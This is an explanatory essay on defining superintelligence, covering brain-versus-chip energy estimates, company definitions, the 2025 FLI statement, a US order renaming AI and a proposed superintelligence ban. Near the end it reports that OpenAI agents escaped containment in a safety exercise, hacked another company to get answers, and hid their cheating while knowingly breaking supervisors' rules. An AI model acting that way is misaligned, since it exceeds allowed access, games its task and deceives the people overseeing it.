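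The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in molecular detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kW for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 GW and divide it by the brain's 12 watts. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation runs that many times slower than a real brain. They give the result of the division as 900 million, but it is about 225 million, so f should be about 7 trillion and their results are four times too high.

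A factor of four hardly matters in an estimate this large. More important, they concede that a machine might reproduce a brain's performance without its biological detail and use 1000 times less energy. They say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But in the case of one person, it would cut the estimate from 970 TW to 0.97 TW, or 0.24 TW with the division corrected. American power stations could generate 1.2 TW in 2022, so a country could power the machine, though it would be enormous. Their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to impossible demands therefore fails if a superintelligence only has to surpass one person.

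### Does a machine have to imitate neurons?

Stiefel and Coggan take f from a simulation, so they assume that an intelligent machine must do about as much computing as a brain simulation. They compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it, and they don't accept that clever programming could reduce the computing needed.

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, calls this kind of assumption a mistake. He remarks that you can get any answer you want if you assume some number of operations per second for the brain and then calculate the energy. He was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 TW and expected computers to take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Stiefel and Coggan's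 figures imply that such a computer would need 324 TW, about 30 times as much.

One of Sandberg's examples is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour, during which a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer can sort the list in fewer than 100,000 basic operations. Sandberg gives an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so the computer uses 0.0025 joules. For this task, it is almost 30 million times *more* efficient than the brain. The ratio f therefore varies between tasks as widely as AI's abilities do.

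A machine that imitates neurons need not imitate everything about them. One standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler model takes 13. If the simpler model captures what matters for thinking, energy use falls about ninetyfold. Sandberg expects special-purpose chips to reduce it by another factor of 10 to 100.

AI's progress since 2023 is strong evidence against an f in the trillions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW. If one brain's worth of thinking took 324 TW, those chips together would do less than a ten-thousandth of a brain's thinking. The total has grown since then, but by far less than ten-thousandfold. Yet in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 6 per cent of mathematics preprints (papers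 posted before peer review) credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

If Stiefel and Coggan answered that mathematics is a limited domain, as they do when dismissing AI's success at writing text, their conclusion would apply only to machines that do everything a brain does. It would not rule out a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work.

### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. When a computer erases one bit of information, it must release at least this much energy as heat:

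E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at a room temperature of 300 kelvins, or 27 °C. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The limit applies only to steps that lose information. A computer that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 loses information, because 5 and 2 also make 7. A *reversible* computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy. Sandberg points out that in practice it would still have to erase its errors.

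Landauer's limit gives the cost of erasing a bit, but nobody knows how many bits a thought has to erase. Two of Sandberg's calculations show how much this matters. (He uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one, so the figures here differ a little from his.)

In the first calculation, a brain does as many operations as a detailed electrical simulation of all its synapses, the junctions between neurons. That is about 1.2 million operations a second per synapse. The brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 8 million erasures a second per synapse, so the brain would be within a factor of ten of the limit. In the second calculation, each signal a neuron sends counts as one yes-or-no decision. With 100 billion neurons firing about once a second, the minimum power is 0.3 billionths of a watt, and the brain uses almost 70 billion times as much.

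### Is energy a tight limit?

The brain's efficiency affects how far a takeoff could go. AI that reaches human level will still have a lot of room to improve its hardware if computers can be a million times more efficient than brains, but little room if brains are already close to the limit. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a device of its size, so he expects a slower takeoff.

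*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes Cannell attacking Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is a factor of about a million from the thermodynamic limit. The two argued about it in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky pointed out that about 10,000 molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and that thousands of charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane. The cell then has to pump the molecules back and the charged atoms out. He couldn't see how such a process could come within even a factor of 1000 of the limit.

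Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. It stores a strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts it as the brain learns, much like a connection in an artificial neural network. A device that represents numbers by quantities of particles needs many particles to be precise, because the random noise in a count of N is roughly the square root of N. A synapse would need around 256², or about 65,000, particles to distinguish 256 levels, the precision of an 8-bit number. Cannell's own estimate is 100,000. Yudkowsky said this sounded like "physical nonsense".

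Another reader thought that Cannell had confused the computing needed to *model* a synapse with the computing the synapse performs. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* draws the same distinction. The Blue Brain figure has the same problem. Cannell may be right that no ordinary device could do a synapse's multiplications using much less energy, but how many of those multiplications thinking requires is a separate question.

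Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that Riedel, a physicist, thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near Landauer's limit. In a comment on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell accepted that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", which excludes reversible computers.

Cannell thinks energy won't constrain the first AGI much but will tightly limit superintelligence, partly because he defines a superintelligence as something that can clearly overpower humanity. He reasons that such a system must, almost by definition, be more intelligent than humanity, and so needs computing power and energy on that scale. He calculates that the world's electricity, which he puts at under 5 TW, could run 250 million AGIs if each needed 20 kW.

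Cannell's 250 million AGIs would equal about 3 per cent of humanity in number. But Genewein and colleagues' standard, with a group of 30,000 experts, takes only as much thinking as 300,000 people do in a year, so 250 million AGIs would be enough for more than 800 systems that meet it. Cannell could accept this without changing his view of the physics, because his conclusion is about a much larger kind of superintelligence.

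Kokotajlo disagreed with Cannell about what follows from the limit. When someone suggested that an intelligence explosion would stall at about a billion brain-equivalents until AI increased the world's energy supply, Kokotajlo replied that humans would have lost control long before then. He also objected to measuring intelligence by energy, arguing that SpaceX's staff use as many calories as an equally large group of high-school pupils, but nobody would call the two groups roughly equivalent.

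The two sides are closer on cost. A reader of the prize post calculated that even if an AI server needed 1000 times as much power as a brain for the same performance, or about 20 kW, its electricity would cost less than the minimum wage. At American prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power costs $3 to $4 an hour. The reader also expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. Cannell largely agreed, though he noted that energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

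### Energy to train and energy to run

The Erasi equation covers only the power needed to run a superintelligence, not the energy needed to train it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations, and that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and failed models. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of what it takes to train such a model.

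Nvidia's H100 chip does up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 20 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.5 to include cooling, networking and everything else in a data centre, which raises the estimate to 50 gigawatt-hours. Real training takes more, because chips rarely reach their peak efficiency. A 20-watt brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, roughly 10,000 times less than the 50 gigawatt-hour estimate.

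But a company can train a model once and copy it, whereas every person has to learn separately. Divided among a million copies, 50 gigawatt-hours is 50 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in three and a half months.

Whether training or running a superintelligence uses more energy depends on how many copies the definition requires. If each copy draws 20 kW, a million copies would take two and a half hours to use as much energy as their training did, while a single copy would take 285 years.

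Today's chatbots use little energy per answer. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop it. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 1.8 minutes, so the chatbot uses less energy than the brain of a person who needs five minutes to write the answer. AI agents use much more, because they read more, produce more and spend longer on each problem. An agent that used 100 times as much energy as the chatbot would use as much as a brain does in three hours.

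### From one expert to all of humanity

If a human brain uses 20 watts and AI hardware needs 1000 times as much energy for the same amount of thinking, matching one brain would take 20 kW. Doing in one year what 30,000 experts do in ten would take the equivalent of 300,000 brains, or 6 GW. Matching the thinking of eight billion people would take 160 TW, about eight times the world's total energy use.

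The factor of 1000 is an assumption, and based on current measurements it could be much smaller or larger. Forethought's 10²⁴ operations, spread over 30 years, are about 10¹⁵ operations a second. On H100 chips, with the same allowance for the rest of the data centre, this would take 1.8 kW, or 90 times the power of a brain. But the median of several estimates that Sandberg cites from AI Impacts is 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would take 1.8 MW, or 90,000 times the power of a brain. The table shows all three ratios.

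| What the system must match | Brain-equivalents | Ratio 90 | Ratio 1000 | Ratio 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One top expert (Patel) | 1 | 1.8 kW | 20 kW | 1.8 MW |
| The human-to-mouse gap (Chalmers), measured in neurons | 1000 | 1.8 MW | 20 MW | 1.8 GW |
| Ten years' work by 30,000 experts in one year (Genewein and colleagues) | 300,000 | 540 MW | 6 GW | 540 GW |
| A million top experts, or one mind a million times faster | 1 million | 1.8 GW | 20 GW | 1.8 TW |
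| Everyone alive (Stiefel and Coggan, without their margin of 3) | 8 billion | 14 TW | 160 TW | 14,000 TW |

The power needed rises a thousandfold from the lowest ratio to the highest, and eight billion times from the easiest definition of superintelligence to the hardest. Better measurements of brains and chips would narrow the range of ratios but not the range of definitions.

The table puts a million copies and a single mind running a million times faster in the same row because a chip's power use rises roughly in proportion to its speed. It also treats brain-equivalents as if they could be bought one at a time, and *Brain Efficiency* explains why this may be wrong. A single chip from 2021 could compute about as fast as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. About a thousand chips could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it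 at once. The first copy would therefore be very expensive, but the next 999 would add little cost.

Companies are building data centres with close to the power needed to match 30,000 experts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1037 MW. The largest one planned, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2263 MW in 2028. These estimates leave out cooling and are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At the lowest ratio, the New Carlisle site could already run the system. At a ratio of 1000, the system would need 6 GW, which is more than any single planned site could supply. But that is only a fifth of what all AI chips needed at the end of 2025, and companies can link several sites.

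At a ratio of 90,000, the same system would need 540 GW. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue, so energy would be a serious obstacle for years. Even if everyone adopted Genewein and colleagues' definition, people who disagree about the ratio would still disagree about how much energy a superintelligence would need.

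None of these figures guarantees the quality of the thinking. A brain uses nearly the same power whatever it is doing. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think?* (2025) reports on a research review which found that demanding, goal-directed tasks use only 5 per cent more energy than rest. A physicist's brain uses hardly more energy developing a theory than watching television. One commenter on the prize post observed that Einstein did not use twice as many watts as other people.

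So 6 GW might power 300,000 brain-equivalents that produce a lot of mediocre work, while a better design, using the power of just one, might produce ideas that no human could have. The table therefore fits definitions based on quantity or speed much better than it fits Bostrom's quality superintelligence.

### How much more efficient could AI become?

AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that rate, a system that needs 6 GW now would need 1.1 GW in five years. The same overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29 per cent a year and would reduce the requirement to 1.7 GW. In its comparison of two Nvidia chips, the B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32 per cent a year, which is closer to the slower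 rate.

AI systems are also using computing power more efficiently. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could support almost 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier.

Forethought estimates how far such gains could go before physics stops them, in a research note that it describes as rough.

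| Source of gains | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Better chips of the present kind | About 2 |
| Chips close to Landauer's limit | About 6 in total |
| More chips, powered from the Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 14 in total |

Today's best chips can do about 10¹³ operations per joule. Forethought assumes that each operation erases about ten bits, so Landauer's limit would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times as many. To estimate the room for more chips, it assumes that AI could take a hundred times its present share of electricity, and that solar power on Earth could provide about 3000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Multiplying these gives a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude.

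The estimate for software is the least certain. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, 5 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. It then added 4 to 10 orders because even a brain learns inefficiently, partly because people spend so little of their lives studying. This gives a range of 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12. But if leading models now take about 10²⁶ operations to train, as Ostrovsky writes, the gap with a human lifetime is 2 orders rather than 5, and the midpoint falls to 9. The estimate also covers only the efficiency of training, not how much less energy a finished system could need to run.

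More efficient chips would reduce the energy needed for both training and running. Improving present designs could make them about 200 times more efficient, which would cut the 160 TW for all of humanity to 0.8 TW, less than American power stations could generate in 2022. At Landauer's limit, the power needed would fall to about 50 MW, a twentieth of what the New Carlisle data centre can supply today. Nobody knows how to build chips that reach this limit, and Cannell would object that moving data also takes energy.

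So far, AI's total energy use has risen despite these gains. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models has been doubling every year, and that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Data centres of all kinds still use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

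Whether superintelligence will need less power over time also depends on whether its definition has a fixed threshold. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with experts who have the technology of 2010, so every improvement in chips or software reduces the power it needs. If a superintelligence instead has to outperform people who use the latest AI, better chips help those people too, and the power it needs may keep rising.

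## What happens when companies and governments use the word?

A researcher who chooses a less demanding definition of superintelligence gets a lower estimate of the energy it needs. When a company puts the word in its mission, the definition determines what the company has promised. Under a law against superintelligence, the definition could determine who goes to prison. In September 2026, President Donald Trump made "Super Intelligence" his government's name for all AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence.

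### What four companies mean

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two of his co-founders used "superintelligence" to mean AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This comparison to a corporation is close to the standard used by Genewein and colleagues, who want a superintelligence to outperform a large group of experts. The founders also proposed that an international authority inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, but gave no figure for either.

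That July, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the research team in May 2024. OpenAI has made a larger promise about AGI, the lower level. In its charter, it commits to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Altman has since written of "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and spoken of "true superintelligence". These phrases suggest that he also recognises a looser sense, but neither specifies the difference.

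Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's aim in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). The letter describes who would use superintelligence rather than how capable it would be. In it, everyone would have an AI that helps them achieve their own goals, perhaps through glasses that capture what the wearer sees. Zuckerberg contrasted this with rivals who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally. On the same day, he defined superintelligence to investors as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way".

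Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, uses the word for something more alarming. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The News International probably got its thousandfold figure from this statement, though Wang may have been describing one possible superintelligence rather than defining the word. If he is right about control, Meta could not safely give everyone a superintelligence that capable as a personal helper, so his statement is compatible with Zuckerberg's only if personal superintelligence is much weaker.

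Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems that tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. One of his examples is "medical superintelligence". A Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books got about 20 per cent right. However good such a system became, *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, would still classify it as narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold and Stockfish, so Microsoft could announce a superintelligence that does not meet the paper's definition of AGI.

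Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced that it had "one goal and one product". Its founding statement did not define superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that he pictures a mind that can learn to do any job, like an exceptionally bright teenager, rather than one that already knows how to do every job. A system could therefore be superintelligent in Sutskever's sense when first released and still be worse at accounting than an ordinary accountant. His description is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues call superhuman adaptable intelligence.

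| Company | What it means by superintelligence | What it has committed itself to | What would break the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI far more capable than AGI | In 2023, a fifth of its computing power at the time for research on control | Spending less, though only the company has the figures |
| Meta | AI that helps individuals; to investors, AI that surpasses humans in every way | Offering it to everyone, and taking care over which models it makes freely available | Hard to say |
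| Microsoft | Advanced, often specialised AI that serves people | Limits on autonomy | Releasing a system that people cannot restrain |
| Safe Superintelligence | A mind that can learn any job | In 2024, no other product first | Selling something else |

Safe Superintelligence's promise is the easiest for outsiders to check, although Sutskever told Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. Microsoft's promise of "limited" autonomy is harder to check, because it could mean a system that needs approval for every action or one that works alone for a month.

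The companies' firmest promises about dangerous systems don't depend on the word "superintelligence". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes Meta as promising to "stop development" and OpenAI as promising to "halt further development" if their technology exceeds their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complains that none of them has done anything meaningful to back up these promises.

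### Is it marketing?

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) calls AI companies' definitions of AGI "very clearly political instruments". It argues that each definition draws attention to certain abilities, makes the company's business model look legitimate and influences what proof investors and regulators ask for. OpenAI's definition, for example, is about economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind's is about most cognitive tasks.

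Meta's and Microsoft's definitions of superintelligence also fit their businesses. Meta sells to individuals and describes a personal superintelligence. Microsoft sells to hospitals and other cautious organisations, and describes one that stays under control. But a company may choose its products because of what it believes about AI, so the fit alone doesn't show that the marketing department chose the definition.

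Companies have also said things about superintelligence that seem bad for business because they invite regulation. OpenAI warned in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and Wang urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. A critic can answer that these warnings also advertise how powerful the product will be, but if both reassurance and alarm count as advertising, no statement could be evidence that a company is doing anything else.

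Chalmers's method of elimination is a fairer test. Without the word, OpenAI's 2023 text still predicts AI that does as much as a large corporation, and Safe Superintelligence still plans to build a machine that can learn any job. Microsoft still plans specialised systems under human control, but its plan doesn't require them to be far better than people at nearly everything. Zuckerberg's letter still describes a helpful assistant that knows its user well, but such an assistant wouldn't have to surpass anyone. The charge that the word is marketing is therefore strongest against Meta's letter, and fairly strong against Microsoft's name for its plan, though both companies may still sincerely want to build something much more powerful.

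A definition that triggers a payment creates different incentives. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived, and the partnership later required independent experts to verify any declaration. A system could meet the profit threshold without being very intelligent, and an extremely intelligent system could still lose money. Fletcher and Vu Khan add that such a threshold may reward a company for postponing the declaration or being vague about its system's abilities. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk instead claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

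Companies have mostly not taken on financial obligations by using the word "superintelligence." Altman can talk about early versions of it without owing anyone money, so he has less reason to define it than a lawyer drafting a contract would.

### What would the 2025 statement prohibit?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Aguirre leads, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*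 (2026), a guide to another of Sanders's bills, quotes this demand.

The definition excludes a medical system that far exceeds every doctor but cannot do anything else, and the statement praises AI tools that could improve health. It also excludes a system that only equals the best expert in every field, because that system does not significantly outperform all humans, so Patel's superintelligence would be legal.

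System A, the invented system that scores 400 in mathematics but only 40 in learning on the job, is harder to classify. It far outperforms the best experts in three of five tasks and beats them slightly in negotiation. It doesn't qualify if learning on the job is an essential cognitive task, but a signatory who sees that as one weakness among hundreds of tasks might say that system A already does "essentially all" of them. The million copies of the best expert are also hard to classify, because the statement doesn't specify whether "all humans" means each person or everyone working together. No single copy outperforms the best human in each field, but together the copies might outperform any group of humans.

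Signatories who agree on what superintelligence is could still disagree about which training runs to prohibit. The proposed prohibition applies to *development*, and a company doesn't know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. Suppose engineers think a planned model has a 5 per cent chance of meeting the definition. One signatory may want to prohibit that training run, while another may accept the risk and want to prohibit only runs with a chance of 50 per cent or more.

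The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, wrote that when companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes a fortune from advertising. Those complaints are about existing chatbots, which the statement would not prohibit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, wrote that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The two men could support the same statement but want very different laws.

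The signatories at least agree that no company should build a machine that far outperforms everyone at everything before scientists know how to control it. Agreement on that extreme case may be enough for a public appeal, but a law also has to deal with system A.

An earlier open letter, in 2023, called on laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Naming a model made the threshold easier to identify than the one in the 2025 statement, though "more powerful" could refer to computing power or ability. But a threshold based on a named model soon goes out of date, while the 2025 threshold is still far above any system that companies have released.

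The guide to the data centre bill quotes both appeals to support a halt to building new AI data centres. Such a data centre could train a superintelligence, but it could also run translation software. A signatory who wanted to prohibit only machines that outperform everyone at almost everything might not recognise a halt to construction as the policy they had signed.

### The US government renames AI

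On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the change applies as far as the law permits, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

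The order uses the statutory definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of goals set by people. Under the statute, such systems also build models from what they perceive and use them to suggest options, so an ordinary thermostat probably doesn't qualify.

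A film recommender meets this definition. People give it the goal of finding films that a subscriber will watch, and it uses the subscriber's viewing history to build a model of their taste and recommend what to watch next. The definition doesn't require it to recommend films better than a friend would, or to surpass anyone at anything else. By this definition, Super Intelligence arrived decades ago, since online shops already used programs to recommend products in the 1990s.

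The administration gave several reasons for the change. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House fact sheet, which argues that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. According to the order, today's most advanced systems far exceed what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

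Each of these points has some merit. "Artificial" can mean either man-made or fake, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be doing more than copying people. But the argument about frontier systems applies to only a small part of what the order renames. The order also covers film recommenders, and nobody in the White House has argued that those opened a new era.

Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, made a similar slip when Giella interviewed him. He said that superintelligence surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, but also described it as intelligence that can surpass humans in multiple disciplines rather than one. He said the new term recognises where the industry is already heading. Today's leading models arguably meet his second description, but not his first.

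According to Stanciuc, Trump and six technology leaders, including Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg and Musk, signed the order's second page. Amodei's signature is a little surprising because he usually prefers the term "powerful AI". Under the order, the six leaders only had to accept a new name for whatever the law already called AI, so their signatures aren't evidence that they share a definition.

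In Chalmers's terms, the change is purely verbal. It can still cause trouble, because "SI" in a federal document means "AI", while people outside the government still use "superintelligence" for something far beyond today's AI. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name*, a note for privacy lawyers, that organisations may have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others.

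For example, suppose a federal agency asks a bank whether it uses SI. The bank has a program that detects stolen credit cards, so under the order the correct answer is yes. A compliance officer who knows the word from Bostrom's book would honestly answer no, and the agency would get the wrong information from every company whose staff understood the word that way.

### The missing definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition, and Kratsios had apparently not published a new one, though he may have submitted one privately.

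If Kratsios proposes the existing definition under a new name, systems that recommend films will still count as Super Intelligence (SI). If he restricts the term to systems that surpass people, the government will have to stop using it for most of what it now calls SI. Wiley points out that several laws depend on the statutory definition of AI, including the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds research and chip manufacturing. Replacing "AI" with a narrowly defined "SI" throughout those laws could exclude ordinary AI from programmes that Congress meant to cover it.

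Congress could also keep both terms, using "AI" for the whole field and "SI" for the most advanced systems. That would be closer to normal usage but would depart from the order's instruction to replace one term with the other.

California rejected the new name within a day. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. A company that sells the same software to both governments may have to call it SI in federal paperwork and AI in state paperwork.

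Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, raised a more interesting objection in early December. He guaranteed that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for advanced language models that have reached, or nearly reached, what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". He wants to reserve the word for something exceptional, but his wording includes models that are only close to superintelligence and excludes superintelligent systems that are not language models. He also didn't explain how high the bar is.

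Giella reports that federal officials have mostly followed the order, but not consistently. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its project to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from one office have "AI" in their names, including Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization.

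These inconsistencies are harmless where everybody knows the two terms mean the same thing. A bigger problem is that "Super Intelligence" makes ordinary projects sound like attempts to build something beyond human control. In a speech in September, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. A listener could take him to mean that America leads in AI generally, or that it will soon have a machine that outperforms all of humanity. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but on 4 December he conceded that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

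### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. According to the press release from Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. The permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement, which would allow the prohibition to end if its two conditions were met.

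The penalties make the definition important. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

According to their summary, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two conditions:

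- It exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The first condition is much easier to meet than any definition of superintelligence in the research literature, because a system that merely matches humans qualifies. It resembles common definitions of AGI and may be weaker, since it requires a broad range of tasks rather than most tasks. The press release uses the more familiar idea of AI that "surpasses" human intelligence, which excludes a system that only equals it.

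The outcome of a criminal case could depend on how a court interprets several of the bill's phrases. The full text may define some of them more closely than the summary does, but on their own they could be interpreted in many ways.

| Phrase | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Human cognitive performance" | That of the best expert | That of an average adult |
| "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most professions | A few dozen tasks |
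| "Can easily be modified" | By its makers, within days | By any skilled person with a copy |
| "Undermining the U.S. government" | Making it unable to govern | Breaking into one agency's computers |

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits. Broad definitions of "superintelligence" would cover a great deal of existing software, while narrow ones might cover nothing yet.

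### Would it outlaw today's AI?

The magazine Reason published *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* in November 2026. The article's main charge, stated in its title, is at least plausible.

Today's leading models solve famous problems in mathematics, write software, translate and answer medical questions. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, compared Claude's coding ability with that of the company's best engineers. If "human" means an average adult, these models probably match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks and so meet the first condition. They can meet it despite their weakness in continual learning, because it doesn't require them to do everything well. They probably don't meet it yet if "human" means the best expert and "a broad range" means most professions.

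The second condition is harder for them to meet. A model that can help someone break into a government computer may be able to "undermine" the government in a loose sense, but disempowering humanity would require much more. A prosecutor would also have to prove, without letting the system try, that it could carry out such a plan.

The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Among these, Roll Call lists the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. These abilities are easier to test, but some are very common.

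Deception is the clearest example. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Sanders's office adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Those agents could deceive humans on any ordinary reading of the word, so the model behind them would be illegal.

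The ban would also cover some programs that nobody fears. Pluribus, a 2019 program, beat professional poker players, partly by bluffing. Bluffing deceives humans, but Pluribus can only play poker. The ban would need an exception for games, or a requirement that the deception be harmful or against the wishes of the people in charge.

The other two characteristics are matters of degree. A model that explains basic chemistry gives a little help to somebody designing a chemical weapon, but no more than a textbook does. An AI agent that rewrites its own list of instructions has arguably modified its own functions, but much less than an agent that retrains itself.

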